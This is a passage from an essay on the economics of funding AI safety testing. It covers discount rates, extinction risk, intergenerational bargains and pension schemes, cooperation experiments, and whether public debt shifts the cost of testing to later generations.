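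For projects that mainly pay off in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of 1.5%, falling to 0.75%. The rate is low because a dollar does more good when people have lost much of what they had. At these rates the $1 trillion is worth about $339 billion. Freeman and Groom do not mention AI, but testing that stops a cyberattack from crippling banks and power stations seems to qualify. The argument is weaker if the worst accidents come after AI has made people rich, and it does not apply to extinction, because there would be no survivors to help.

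### When AI makes later people rich

Rapid growth could push the discount rate far above the rates in official guidance. At the 30% yearly growth considered in Growiec and Prettner's planner model, with η at 1 and δ at zero, $1 trillion in 100 years would be worth about $4 today. Market interest rates might also rise. If testing only made later generations, already this wealthy, a little wealthier, the present generation would have no reason to sacrifice anything for it.

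The Ramsey rule values small additions to what people already consume, so its discount for later generations being richer does not apply to preventing their extinction. Someone who would otherwise never live, or would die young, gains a whole life, and a life is not worth less because the person living it is rich.

A year of good health does not lose value as incomes rise, so the British Treasury used a separate discount rate of 1.5% for health, which left out the 2% for growth. Freeman and Groom would instead discount health at the same rate as everything else, but increase its money value as people get richer. If that value rises by 2% a year, the two methods give almost the same answer. The same reasoning applies to lives saved in the future. If people who are ten times as rich would pay ten times as much to avoid a given risk of death, the higher value of their lives cancels the growth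 part of the discount when η is 1, leaving only δ and any allowance for risk, however fast the economy grows.

An official who assesses safety testing should therefore value its effects on goods and lives separately. Preventing fraud or a week of lost production protects goods, so the official should apply a growth discount to those benefits. Saved lives need their own value, which should rise with income. If the official discounts both at 30%, the future of humanity will look almost worthless merely because it is likely to be prosperous.

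Freeman and Groom also say that a standard discount rate does not suit projects large enough to change growth. They recommend that officials directly estimate the effects on people's welfare, and use other methods where a loss would be irreversible.

### When there may be no later people

Even someone who gives every generation equal weight has a reason to discount, because later generations may never exist. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, the chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy a benefit in 100 years is about 37%.

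*The Paradox of Doom* distinguishes the risk of human extinction from the ordinary risk of death. Growiec and Prettner call the yearly chance that an individual dies *m* and the yearly chance that humanity dies out *M*. A selfish person discounts for both, since she cannot enjoy a benefit once she is dead, whatever the cause. To her, a benefit one year away is worth (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*) times what it would be worth today.

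Now suppose she cares about her descendants as much as about herself, and births replace deaths. Her own death no longer gives her a reason to discount, because someone she cares about will enjoy the benefit in her place. The share rises only to 1 − *M*, because her descendants cannot outlive humanity.

The paradox arises when people raise their estimate of *M*. They discount the future more, so long-term investments become less attractive, including those that would prevent extinction. With less prevention the danger grows, and people discount the future even more. Growiec and Prettner offer this as one explanation for why the world spends so little on catastrophic risks.

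They allow an exception when people believe that the spending will lower *M* itself. Safety testing is meant to do this, so the exception matters more than their brief treatment of it suggests. In an invented case, AI creates a single period of danger. If humanity survives it, the extinction risk is 0.1% a year and humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years. Testing that lowers the initial danger by one percentage point then adds about 10 years to humanity's expected future. The gain is the same whether the danger falls from 2% to 1% or from 20% to 19%, so a greater initial danger does not make that testing less valuable. Large risks may also be easier to reduce by a whole point, which is why the best level of spending in Jones's formula rises with the risk.

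The paradox still holds when testing does not reduce other dangers. If humanity faces a 10% risk every year after getting through the first period, it can expect to last only about 10 more years. The same one-point reduction in first-period risk then adds about five weeks. Someone who expects one lethal technology after another has less reason to pay for protection against the first, unless the research also helps against the others. This is a reason to fund testing methods that will still work on later systems.

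The paradox also comes from a mathematical model and depends on what people believe about the risk. Growiec and Prettner think people might support a pause or a line of safety research if they were convinced it would work. Warnings about AI may therefore need to come with evidence that testing lowers the danger.

Governments can easily count the same risk twice when discounting future benefits. Britain's old 1% rate for catastrophe covered the risks of extinction, individual deaths and projects becoming obsolete, without a separate figure for each. An analyst who used that rate and also multiplied the benefits by the chance that humanity survives would have discounted for extinction twice.

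### How much to spend and who pays

Suppose a testing programme costs $60 billion now and yields a benefit of $1 trillion in 100 years. At the experts' median discount rate of 2%, that benefit is worth $138 billion today, so the programme is worth running. At 3%, it is worth only $52 billion, and the government should spend the money on something else. The discount rate can therefore determine whether to run the programme and, with enough information about costs and benefits, how large it should be.

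The discount rate does not determine who pays the $60 billion. Freeman and Groom recommend that officials also list a long-lived project's undiscounted costs and benefits year by year, so that ministers can discuss its fairness separately.

Someone who accepts the whole theory behind the Ramsey rule could also work out an ideal division of consumption between generations. Broome and Foley accept that, on both Stern's and Nordhaus's theories, the best outcome requires a sacrifice from people alive today. They still propose compensating the present generation for cutting emissions, because years of climate negotiations have shown that governments will not agree to the sacrifice. They don't think polluters have a right to the money. Each generation can decide whether to accept such a deal by comparing its own prospects with and without it, which requires no social discount rate.

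## How could people not yet born take part in a bargain?

In an ordinary bargain, each side can refuse and each has something the other wants. People born in 2080 cannot agree to a deal today or send anything back to pay for it. Hauser (2025) points out in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* that this rules out direct reciprocity, one of the main ways people keep cooperating. The people who paid may also have died before the benefit arrives.

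People not yet born cannot consent to a bargain, so economists ask which deals they would accept if they could negotiate. They assume that people would accept any deal that left them better off than no deal. This hypothetical consent is much weaker than real consent, but later people do have one real choice, because they can refuse to pay once they are alive.

### Windward and Leeward

Broome and Foley use a story about two islands to explain how a payment could travel backwards in time. The wind blows from Windward Island to Leeward Island and carries smog from Windward's factories. The smog doesn't harm the Windward Islanders, so they keep producing it until a little more would bring them no further benefit. They would lose almost nothing by cutting back slightly, and the Leeward Islanders would gladly pay for cleaner air. If Leeward paid Windward a small fee to cut back, both islands would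 be better off.

Now suppose the wind is so strong that nothing from Leeward can reach Windward. The Leeward Islanders cannot pay the fee, so the air gets cleaner only if the Windward Islanders make a sacrifice. Later generations seem to be in the same position as the Leeward Islanders.

But suppose the Windward Islanders also regularly float presents down to Leeward. They can then reduce their smog and keep a few of the presents as payment. As long as they keep only a few, the Leeward Islanders gain more from the clean air than they lose in presents. Leeward has in effect paid Windward without sending anything against the wind.

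Broome and Foley think this last version best describes how generations are related, because people leave their successors roads, cities and unused natural resources as well as pollution. By leaving less, they can make a backward transfer, which shifts resources from later people to themselves. In the example with generations A, B and C, A pays 100 units for testing and gets only 30 back. It could recover the other 70 by investing 70 units less in the buildings and machines it leaves behind. B and C would inherit 70 units less but gain 270 units from the testing.

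This only works if A meant the capital as a gift. A generation that builds purely for its own use, and benefits its heirs by accident, gains nothing by building less. Broome and Foley doubt that people are so selfish. Most people with wealth leave some of it to their heirs, although they could spend it all on an income for life.

Even a selfish generation A could be paid for protecting a generation C that is not yet born. The generation between them, B, would pay A when A is old, and C would pay B when B is old. Pensions already work this way: today's workers pay for today's retired people and expect the next workers to do the same for them. A government could therefore reward A for protecting C by raising pensions, first for A and later for B.

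### Dividing the gain

In the example, B can compensate A without help from C. The testing is worth 70 units to B, which is exactly what A needs to break even. But C gains 200 units and could pay too, so many other divisions are possible.

| Division | B pays A | C pays B | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C pays nothing | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Equal shares | 136.7 | 133.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
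| B gets everything | 70 | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| A gets everything | 270 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Every row in the table, and every division in between, is a Pareto improvement on no testing, so the requirement that nobody should lose doesn't determine the division. With equal shares, B pays A almost twice what the testing is worth to B, because B expects to get most of the money back from C. The table leaves out interest. If B waited 30 years for C's payment and could have earned 2% a year elsewhere, it would want about 1.8 units back for each unit it had advanced.

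In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties choose the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. Gains of 50, 50 and 100 have a product of 250,000, while three gains of 66.7 have a product of about 296,000. In this example, Nash's rule leads to equal shares.

The gains in Nash's rule depend on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The table assumes that A would do no testing without a deal, so everyone starts from zero. If a law already required A to test, A would have to spend the 100 units anyway, and neither B nor C would have a selfish reason to contribute.

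A small change in B's benefit can also matter a great deal to C, which has a reason to pay only for testing that would not otherwise happen. If the testing were worth 80 units to B instead of 70, A and B would together get 110 units from an outlay of 100. They would be better off funding it without C than doing nothing, so C could wait and get its 200 units for free.

This gives A an incentive to look reluctant. A generation that openly cares about its descendants would test its systems anyway and get nothing for it, while one that threatened to release them untested could demand most of C's gain. Whether such a demand is extortion is a moral question that can't be settled by calculating the gains.

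### The climate-pension deal

In the draft paper *The Climate-Pension Deal*, von Below, Dennig and Jaakkola (2016) work out such a bargain for climate change. Each generation in their model lives for two 25-year periods. The young work and save, and the old live on their savings and any pension. Emissions warm the planet and lower production in later periods. The two generations alive at any time can agree on how much to cut emissions and how much the young should pay the old.

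The bargain begins with the old and the young alive in the first period. The old will not live to benefit from lower emissions, so the young pay them just enough to leave them as well off as they would have been without any climate policy. The young keep whatever gain is left.

Von Below and colleagues then add the next generation, as though it could already bargain. It wants deeper cuts, and it can pay for them when it is young and its predecessors are old. The two earlier generations keep the welfare they reached in their own deal, and the new one receives all the additional gain. The model repeats this step until 11 generations have joined.

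Under this rule, C would pay nothing and gain 200 units, because A and B have no surplus to share between themselves and C receives everything its arrival adds. In the climate model, too, most of the gains go to people in the distant future.

Like Broome and Foley's proposal, this bargain needs no social discount rate. Von Below and colleagues start from how well each generation would live without a policy, and require that no generation end up worse off. The result matches what a planner would choose if they discounted each later generation's welfare by 1% to 1.2% a year, but the bargain doesn't require anyone to justify that rate.

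They compare their bargain with two standard policies that maximise total welfare across generations. One discounts later generations' welfare at a rate inferred from market interest rates, and the other gives every generation equal weight.

| Policy | Tax per tonne of carbon in 2015 | Effect on the first generations |
|---|---|---|
| Market discounting, no compensation | $111 | Small loss |
| Equal weight, no compensation | $1,010 | Much larger loss |
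| Bargain with pensions | $232 | No loss |

With market discounting, the first old generation loses the equivalent of 0.1% of its consumption, and the first young generation loses about half as much. The loss to the old lasts for 25 years, so it adds up to slightly more than the loss from a typical recession, which lowers income by about 2% for one year. Von Below and colleagues are therefore not surprised that climate policies without compensation meet opposition.

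The pension payments in the bargain never exceed 2% of GDP. For the first century, the young can cover them from their share of the carbon tax revenue. After that, the payments take less than 1% of young people's income. Safety testing should need far smaller payments than rebuilding the world's energy supply. Even the roughly $50 billion a year that the corrected version of Jones's short formula gives for the United States is less than 0.2% of GDP.

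However, a bargain over AI would have a weaker starting point. Von Below and colleagues could take their forecast of a world without climate policy from an established model, but no comparable forecast exists for a world without AI safety testing. Some experts expect almost certain disaster in that world, while others expect very little harm. Bargaining avoids a dispute about how much later people count, but everyone still has to agree on what would happen to those people without a bargain.

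The possibility of extinction makes the starting point even worse. If nobody would be alive in C's time without the testing, C could give up nearly everything and arguably still be better off than with no deal. Von Below and colleagues see a similar difficulty with extreme climate change. They suggest the bargain could guarantee every generation a minimum standard of living, which would limit how much earlier generations could demand for not causing a disaster.

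### Why would anyone keep paying?

C's payment is due long after A finishes the testing, and C benefits from the results whether or not it pays. If C were the last generation, it would keep its 133.3 units. B would foresee this and refuse to pay A more than the testing was worth to B.

Dao, Burghaus and Edenhofer (2016) look for an arrangement that selfish generations would keep up without a court or government to force them. In *Self-Enforcing Intergenerational Social Contract as a Source of Pareto Improvement*, each generation of workers spends part of its income on reducing pollution and tops up the investment income of the people who have just retired. When these workers retire, the next generation tops up theirs.

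Workers keep paying because their successors will check, and a generation that skips either payment gets no top-up in old age. The threat is credible because the successors save money by carrying it out and keep their own right to a top-up, as long as they go on reducing pollution. The arrangement therefore continues even if one generation is selfish.

In earlier models of this kind, people stayed in the scheme only if the population was growing, so that many workers paid for few retired people. Dao and colleagues avoid this requirement by tying the top-up to investment income. If 30% of all income goes to owners of capital and 70% to workers, a payment of 4.3% of wages raises the investment income of retired people by 10%. People have to save to receive the top-up, so they still have an incentive to invest.

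The scheme can support only modest spending. With the values Dao and colleagues use in their simulations, their formula lets each generation spend at most about 1.6% of its income on reducing pollution, while it pays about 9.5% of its wages to retired people. People join mainly for the pension, and contributing to the public good is a condition of belonging. That 1.6% would be far less than some of the sacrifices Growiec and Prettner's planner would make, but it would pay for a great deal of safety testing.

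The scheme also depends on private savings earning low returns. With the same values, once the economy has settled down, money people save during their working lives grows by only about 4% in total before they retire. If those savings doubled in an economy that was not growing, each generation would do better to leave the scheme and save for itself.

Dao and colleagues identify several ways the arrangement can fail. If people know which generation will be the last to take part, that generation will not pay, so the one before it will not pay either, and so on back to the first. An unknown end date does less damage. The arrangement also fails if successors cannot punish a generation that cheats.

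Below a certain income, workers lose so much by giving up part of it that no payment their successors are willing to make can compensate them. Delaying an agreement can push a society below that level, because pollution makes the economy less productive. In some of the simulations, a society that waits too long ends up permanently poor and polluted, although an early agreement would have prevented this.

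Safety testing fits this model best when the work is ongoing. If each generation develops new systems that need new tests, it can do its own testing and pay the generation that tested before it. A single programme that protects everyone forever leaves later people no work to continue. They would also find it hard to judge whether their predecessors had earned the money. People can measure carbon in the air, but safety is harder to measure, because a century without a disaster might mean that the tests worked or that the danger was never serious. Good records of the tests would help later people judge which explanation is more likely.

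Automation could also undermine the arrangement. If AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, a smaller amount of wages has to fund a top-up on a larger amount of investment income. With the other values unchanged, the scheme stops working once owners of capital receive more than about 36% of all income.

Von Below and colleagues are more hopeful about commitment, because governments find it very hard to abolish pensions even where less than a third of the population receives them. Retired people vote in large numbers, and many workers care about their parents. Hauser describes a 2024 experiment by Freitas-Groff and others with overlapping generations. It found only limited evidence that self-interest keeps people cooperating, but overlap still helped, through a mixture of altruism and some expectation of getting something back.

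### The smoker and the asthmatics

In *Making Our Children Pay for Mitigation*, which is about climate change only, Maltais (2015) asks why nobody has arranged to prevent dangerous warming if the world could do so without anyone giving anything up. He answers that full compensation would cost far more than its supporters think.

He imagines a smoker in a room full of people with asthma. They suffer far more from the smoke than the smoker enjoys his cigarettes, so quitting would produce a large gain in welfare. But that gain consists of avoided asthma attacks, which the asthmatics cannot give the smoker in exchange for quitting. If they own little else and the smoker loves smoking, they cannot offer him enough to stop. There may therefore be no deal that both sides would accept, even when a harm is hugely wasteful.

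The same problem can arise for A, B and C. Suppose C's 200 units are mostly the value of being alive and safe, and C can spare only 50 units of ordinary goods. C can pay B at most 50, so B can pay A at most 120 without ending up worse off, and the three cannot get equal shares. If B can spare only 40 units while it is young, A cannot break even, although the testing is worth three times what it costs.

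Maltais also suspects that the present generation gives something up when it moves money out of ordinary investment. People build most roads, hospitals and factories because they want to use them or profit from them, and the benefit to later generations is largely a by-product. Broome and Foley thought this selfish case unlikely. Their approach through pensions is still possible, but Maltais thinks it would cost more than it seems to.

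In his example, workers put an extra 1% of their earnings into fighting climate change, and their children later add 1% of theirs to the workers' pensions. The workers still lose. Their money goes into projects that do less for economic growth during their lifetimes, so they retire in a poorer economy than they otherwise would have. They also give up things they liked, such as meat and foreign travel, and get the money back in old age, when many would rather have spent it earlier. Their children would therefore have to pay considerably more than 1% to compensate them.

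His objection is less serious for the direct cost of testing. Engineers' salaries and computing power have market prices, and few people are attached to untested AI the way many are to meat. Later generations would mainly have to replace money with money, in amounts that are small compared with the economy.

### Paying people for a delay

Delay is harder to compensate for, because money cannot repay someone who dies waiting for a treatment the system would have provided. Compensation is still possible when the risk is small and spread over many people. Suppose the delay raises each American's chance of dying by one in 100,000. At a value of $10 million per statistical life, avoiding that risk is worth about $100 to each person, or $33 billion for the whole country. If the government paid everyone $100 in advance, most people might consider that fair. Around 3,300 of them would then die because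 of the delay, so a deal that improved everyone's prospects at the start would still leave some people worse off in the end.

It is harder to compensate a patient who already knows that she has only weeks to live. The delay could take away nearly all the life she had left to gain, and she has little time to spend any money she receives. She may be glad of money for her children, but that depends on her generosity towards them. Old people have a milder form of the same problem. They lose the most from a long delay, on Bostrom's figures, and a higher pension in 20 years is worth little to someone who is 85.

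A bargain that leaves nobody worse off is therefore realistic for the money spent on testing and for short delays that cause no deaths. For longer delays, reducing the loss makes more sense than compensating people for it. A developer might, for example, release a narrow medical tool early and hold back the general system it came from.

### Would voters pay without compensation?

All these bargains assume that the present generation will refuse to make a sacrifice. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested this assumption with a game for groups of five. Each group represented a generation and began with a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 units, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. There was an 80% chance that another group would follow, but its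 members could not reward or punish earlier players.

A purely selfish player would take 20 units. The fair amount was 10, so players who cared about the next group had to give up half of what they could have earned. When everyone decided alone, 68% of them took 10 or less, but only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation had refilled, and none lasted until the fourth. One greedy player could ruin a pool, because four people taking 10 units and one taking 20 add up to 60.

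In another 20 games, the five players voted on how much to take, and everyone had to take the median (middle) vote. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Three players who voted for 10 units could now overrule two who voted for 20. More players also chose 10 or less (88% compared with 68%), probably in part because they no longer feared that others would exploit their restraint.

Voting still worked fairly well when players had to give up more to preserve the pool. For every 10 units that Hauser and colleagues cut from the limit of 50, a pool's chance of survival fell by about 15 percentage points. Lowering the chance of another generation by 10 percentage points reduced a pool's chance of survival by only about 5 points.

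Voting failed when some players could ignore the result. In another set of games, a vote among three players bound only those three, and the other two took whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate thousands of longer games. After 15 generations, 84% of the pools survived if the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5% if it bound three of the five players. The same problem could arise with AI, where voters in one country might accept the cost of careful testing while a developer elsewhere released a dangerous system without it.

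The experiment shows that many people will give something up for strangers who can never repay them. It is weaker evidence of how much they would give up as taxpayers. The players were short-term workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs, as Evonomics notes, and they were sharing out units that the experimenters had given them. They also knew exactly how much they could take before the pool collapsed, whereas nobody knows how much AI testing is enough.

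Paying for tests is also more like contributing to a fund than leaving something in a pool. Lohse and Waichman (2020) studied such contributions in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*. Groups had to raise a minimum sum for a project that would benefit only later groups, and they seldom managed it through voluntary contributions alone. Letting members punish one another helped, but only partly.

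People are usually more generous when they might also benefit. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (2021), Chang, Kristensen and colleagues gave players a 50% chance of receiving the resource they had left for others. This generally made them leave more, though not when they heard recordings of people chatting, which may have made the group seem larger. Many people alive today have a similar stake in AI safety.

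A group can also appoint someone to speak for later people. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which one member of a group of three acted as a deputy for future generations. According to that article, groups with a deputy made more sustainable choices. A deputy cannot consent on behalf of the unborn, but could object when a proposed deal leaves them with all the costs.

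Hauser reports a study by Andre and colleagues in which Americans received $450 and could give any part of it to a charity that fights climate change. On average they gave half, and only 6% gave nothing. They thought that 51% of people were willing to fight climate change, when the true figure in the study was 62%, and they gave more once they learned this. If voters feel the same way about AI safety, the present generation might pay for some testing beyond what serves its own interest, without asking later generations for anything in return.

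## Can public debt make later generations pay?

If voters will pay only for the testing they want for themselves, a government can borrow money for more and leave later taxpayers to repay it. Governments have often borrowed this way in wartime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Debt* (2010), American debt grew from $49 billion in mid-1941 to $269 billion in mid-1946. Americans who were children during the war later paid taxes that helped cover the interest. But economists disagreed for decades about whether such borrowing actually moves a project's cost to later generations.

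### A loan needs a living lender

When a government borrows $100 to test an AI system, someone alive today lends the money, and the engineers and chips it pays for cannot do other work. When the loan falls due in 30 years, the government taxes the people who inherited the debt to repay the people who inherited the bonds, so that generation owes the money to itself. Broome and Foley therefore concede that public debt is not literally borrowing from the future.

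Lerner (1961), in *The Burden of Debt*, explained the point with two families, the Lowells and the Thomases. If the Lowells borrow from the Thomases, they can spend now and pay later, so it seems to them that resources have arrived from the future. But the Thomases go without in the meantime. A country that borrows only from its own citizens contains both families, so the country as a whole gains nothing from the loan. A project uses up resources while people are carrying it out, even if a loan finances it.

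Lerner allowed two exceptions. Foreign lenders can supply the resources now and take them back later. Borrowing can also make later generations poorer if it reduces investment, because they inherit fewer factories and machines. He thought the second unlikely in 1960, when America had many idle workers and factories.

Some economists still take Lerner's side. The Levy Institute's *In What Sense Does Government Debt “Burden”?* describes repayment as a transfer from taxpayers to bondholders, which may be unfair to the taxpayers but doesn't make the country poorer. On this view, cutting the debt quickly could harm later generations more than keeping it, because it would lower incomes now and leave houses, hospitals and schools unbuilt.

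### The taxpayer who had no choice

The economist James Buchanan had already argued the opposite in 1958, in a chapter available on Econlib as *Concerning Future Generations*. Someone who buys a government bond chooses to give up money now for more money later, so she does not lose. Since today's taxpayers pay nothing extra either, Buchanan concluded that the cost falls on later taxpayers, who have to pay whether they like it or not.

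He suggested asking who suffers if the government wastes borrowed money. Suppose it borrows for AI tests that turn out to be useless. The bondholder still receives her interest, and today's taxpayer has lost nothing. The later taxpayer bears the loss because she pays for tests that never protected her.

Buchanan assumed full employment, borrowing too small to affect interest rates, and lenders who would otherwise have put their money into private investment. He also counted anyone alive in a later period as a "future generation", even if the period began the next year and the people were the same. His argument therefore shows that borrowing can postpone a cost, but not that the cost falls on people not yet born. If a government repays its safety-testing debt within ten years, most of the taxpayers who repay it will have been alive when it borrowed.

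Three other economists, Bowen, Davis and Kopf, used a meaning of "generation" closer to the ordinary one. They followed people born at the same time and asked whose consumption fell over a whole lifetime. In the earlier example, again without interest, generation A is old and B is young when the government borrows 100 units from B to pay for testing. B consumes 100 units less while young. When B is old, the government taxes C 100 units and repays B.

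Lerner is right that the people alive during the testing consumed 100 units less in total. But B gets its 100 units back, A never pays, and C bears the whole cost. With the benefits included, A gains 30 units, B 70 and C 100. The bond has the same effect as the pension transfers described earlier.

Lerner dismissed this as a trick of definition. He said that Bowen, Davis and Kopf had renamed lenders "this generation" and taxpayers "the next", and that the government could have moved the cost between them at once by taxing one group instead of the other. That reply works if both groups are alive when the government borrows, but it fails in Bowen, Davis and Kopf's example, where 21-year-olds lend the money and a new set of 21-year-olds repays it 44 years later. The government could not have taxed the second group at the start, because they would not be born for another 23 years. Murphy, in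 *Government Debt and Future Generations*, reports that economists who follow Buchanan also base their case on this overlap between generations.

### Less capital, or larger bequests

A third argument starts from Lerner's own exception about investment. In *Long-run implications of alternative fiscal policies*, Modigliani (1961) argued that government debt burdens later people because it leaves them with less capital. In the usual mechanism, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, extra government spending in a fully employed economy pushes up interest rates. Businesses then build fewer factories and households buy fewer homes, a fall in private investment called crowding out. Later people inherit less capital and so produce less.

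The Congressional Research Service called this the consensus among economists. In their earlier survey, *Government Debt* (1998), Elmendorf and Mankiw attributed much the same view to most economists and almost all policymakers. Interest paid to domestic bondholders adds nothing to the loss, since one citizen receives what another pays. If the government printed the money instead of borrowing it, prices would rise, and people alive today would bear most of the cost as their cash lost value.

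The effect on capital could disappear if people anticipated the taxes needed to service the debt. In the nineteenth century, David Ricardo compared two ways to pay for a war. At 5% interest, a government could tax a citizen £2,000 once, or borrow the money and tax him £100 every year forever. If he expected the later taxes, he would feel equally poor either way and cut his spending at once. Buchanan objected that people who own no assets would not adjust in this way.

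The economist Robert Barro extended the argument to people who will die before the taxes are due. If parents care about their children's welfare as much as their own, they will save whatever they don't pay in tax today and leave it to their children, who can use it to pay the later tax. Private saving then rises by as much as the government borrows, so investment does not fall, and the people alive when the government borrows bear the cost. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that some people have no children or do not value their children's welfare so highly. It also found that private saving doesn't track government borrowing closely enough to fit Barro's theory.

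| Position | Who bears the cost | What the position depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Lerner | People alive when the project uses resources | Domestic lenders, and no fall in investment |
| Buchanan | Later taxpayers | Buying a bond is voluntary, so it counts as no sacrifice |
| Bowen, Davis and Kopf | Whichever generation pays taxes to retire the debt | A generation means people born together, and its loss is measured over a lifetime |
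| Modigliani | Later people, who inherit less capital | Full employment, and private saving that does not rise enough to replace the borrowed money |
| Barro | People alive when the government borrows | Parents who value their children's welfare like their own and adjust their bequests |

Lerner is right that the living must supply the engineers and chips, but public debt can still make later people poorer if it leaves them less capital or requires them to repay an older generation. These positions therefore conflict less than the dispute suggests.

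If Barro's theory is right, public debt couldn't compensate generation A, but there would also be less reason to compensate it. A grandmother who values her grandchildren's welfare like her own would already want the testing that protects them. She might still wait for other families to pay, and an ordinary tax could solve that problem.

### From bonds to less investment

Broome and Foley rely on Modigliani's mechanism. Crowding out is the purpose of their plan, though most people treat it as an unwelcome side effect of government borrowing.

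Suppose a country produces 1,000 units a year, consumes 800 and invests 200, and its government wants 10 of those units for safety testing. A tax would come largely out of consumption, while a bond would draw on people's savings. Someone who would have financed a warehouse buys the bond, interest rates rise slightly, and companies cancel projects that no longer cover the cost of borrowing. If all 10 units come out of investment, people still consume 800 units but invest only 190, so the present generation pays for the testing by leaving less to later generations.

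Broome and Foley think this is efficient because higher interest rates eliminate the projects with the lowest returns. A world government could order builders to switch from roads to wind farms, but in a capitalist economy governments have to influence investors indirectly.

The borrowed money would also compensate people who lose from the change. In the climate case, these include consumers who pay more for energy and owners of coal and oil who have to leave it in the ground. Broome and Foley would pay the owners only what their reserves are worth, which is less than the market value because burning them all would wreck the economy that buys the fuel. A similar rule seems reasonable for AI developers. If a company's expected profits depend on releasing a system that would probably fail its tests, a government that delays the release should not have to replace all those profits.

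In a recession, when workers and factories are idle, the government can borrow without competing much with private investors, so borrowing shifts little or no cost to later people. The testing also costs the present generation less, because it uses resources that would otherwise sit idle. But a general recession may not leave AI specialists or advanced chips idle. If they remain scarce, testers will take them from other technical work.

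### What the testing has to be worth

Later people benefit from the exchange only if the testing is worth more to them than the investment they lose. Suppose the government displaces 100 units of investment that would have earned 3% a year, and that its owners would have reinvested the earnings. After 30 years the investment would have grown to:

100 × 1.03³⁰ ≈ 243 units

The testing must therefore be worth more than 243 units to people living then. The threshold rises quickly with the return on the lost investment.

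| Yearly return on the lost investment | What 100 units would have become after 30 years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 135 |
| 3% | 243 |
| 5% | 432 |
| 7% | 761 |

Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argues in *Public Debt and Low Interest Rates* that, in general, public debt does less harm when capital earns less. He also suspects that the usual measures overstate what capital earns. If higher interest rates mainly stop the weakest projects, as Broome and Foley expect, the harm depends more on the return on those projects than on the average return on all investment.

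If people buy the bonds with 60 units of savings and 40 units they would have spent on themselves, the present generation gives up 40 units of consumption, and people living 30 years later lose about 146 units at a 3% return. If all 100 units come from investment, but the owners would have spent the yearly earnings instead of reinvesting them, people in the years between lose 3 units a year, and those living 30 years later lose only the original 100.

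Interest can also make a deal that looked attractive without it a bad one. In the example, A could recover its 70 units by investing less. If C would have inherited that investment 30 years later, C loses about 170 units at a 3% annual return, but the testing is worth 200 units to C, so C is still better off. At 5%, C loses about 303 units and would be better off with no deal.

### A bank for three centuries

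Carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere so slowly that climate change unfolds over 200 to 400 years, while 50 years is usually considered long for a bond. Britain once issued bonds called consols, which had no repayment date, but Broome and Foley think only a few governments could borrow on reasonable terms for centuries. They therefore propose a World Climate Bank that could sell bonds lasting, say, 300 years.

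The bank would need a reliable income to pay interest. It could receive the proceeds of a global carbon tax, or have first claim on them. Governments that limit emissions with tradable permits could give the bank some permits to sell. Both sources would shrink as people stopped burning fossil fuels, so the bank could also claim a share of its members' general tax revenue, up to a limit.

Broome and Foley propose that member governments own the bank jointly, as they own the IMF and the World Bank. A country's votes could depend on how much it had paid in and how exposed it was to climate damage. If a member left, the bank might be unable to pay its bondholders. To discourage countries from leaving, the proposal would require them to belong to the bank before they could belong to the World Trade Organization, the IMF or the World Bank.

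Central banks could hold the bonds in their reserves, which would create steady demand and encourage private savers to buy them too. Lenders would also want protection from inflation, since even a small yearly rise in prices would destroy most of the value of a 300-year bond. The bank could therefore link its interest payments to the purchasing power of several major currencies. If it sold 50-year bonds and replaced them as they fell due, it would still face the problem of trust, because each generation of lenders would have to believe that the next would take over.

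Broome and Foley published a new version of the proposal in 2022. Rendall would welcome such a bank if states could agree on it, but he doubts that they all have the ability or the will to take on so much debt. He also mentions Arpad Cseh's plan for an international climate fund that would borrow money and pay members according to how much they cut their emissions. The fund would reward countries for taking part instead of threatening them with exclusion.

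### Who uses the investment that disappears?

Maltais's objection that people invest mainly for their own benefit applies to these bonds too. Lawlor (2016) goes further in *The Absurdity of Economists’ Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, doubting that any ordinary investment benefits only later generations. Officials who assess public projects commonly regard 20 or 30 years as a long horizon, and discounting makes benefits that come much later count for little. Few projects could therefore pass such an assessment without helping somebody already alive.

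Cutting these investments would therefore soon hurt people. Lawlor's example is road maintenance. Potholes and other rough surfaces do more than $100 of damage to the average American vehicle, and delaying repairs by two or three years more than doubles their cost. Later generations also lose if they have to rebuild a road or bridge that their predecessors could have maintained cheaply.

The road example is a better argument against careless budget cuts than against crowding out. The repair saves drivers so much money that a sensible government would keep paying for it when interest rates rose. The warehouse investor isn't harmed, because she holds a bond that pays interest. But Lawlor is right that some of the cost would stay with the present generation. A worker who would have had a job in the warehouse might earn less elsewhere, and taxpayers start paying interest long before their grandchildren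 do.

Borrowing for AI testing should cost later generations little. Suppose the United States borrowed $50 billion for a year of testing, and all of it came out of investment that earns 3%. The country would lose $1.5 billion of output a year, or about $4.50 per American. After ten years of such borrowing, the yearly loss would be about $45 each. That loss matters, but the testing could easily make up for it within the same people's lifetimes.

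Compensation can also cost more than the thing it replaces. Lawlor cites experiments in which people demanded more money to give something up than they would have paid to get it. Someone who has just bought a house for £350,000, the most she was willing to pay, will probably want more than that if the government decides to demolish it. This difference matters little for the direct cost of testing, but more when a government withdraws an AI system that people already use. Compensating people for waiting is probably cheaper than compensating them for losing a service they rely on, which is another reason to test before release.

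Governments also have limited room to borrow. As debt grows, lenders worry more about default and demand higher interest, which makes the debt harder to repay. Maltais expects a generation that dislikes sacrifices to use its remaining credit on schools or hospitals for itself. The International Energy Agency wanted an extra $1 trillion a year of climate investment worldwide, equal to nearly half of the net $2.1 trillion that the rich countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development borrowed in 2013. An AI programme of $50 billion a year would equal only about 2.4% of that borrowing, so it would reach Maltais's limit much later, though it would still compete with every other use of public credit.

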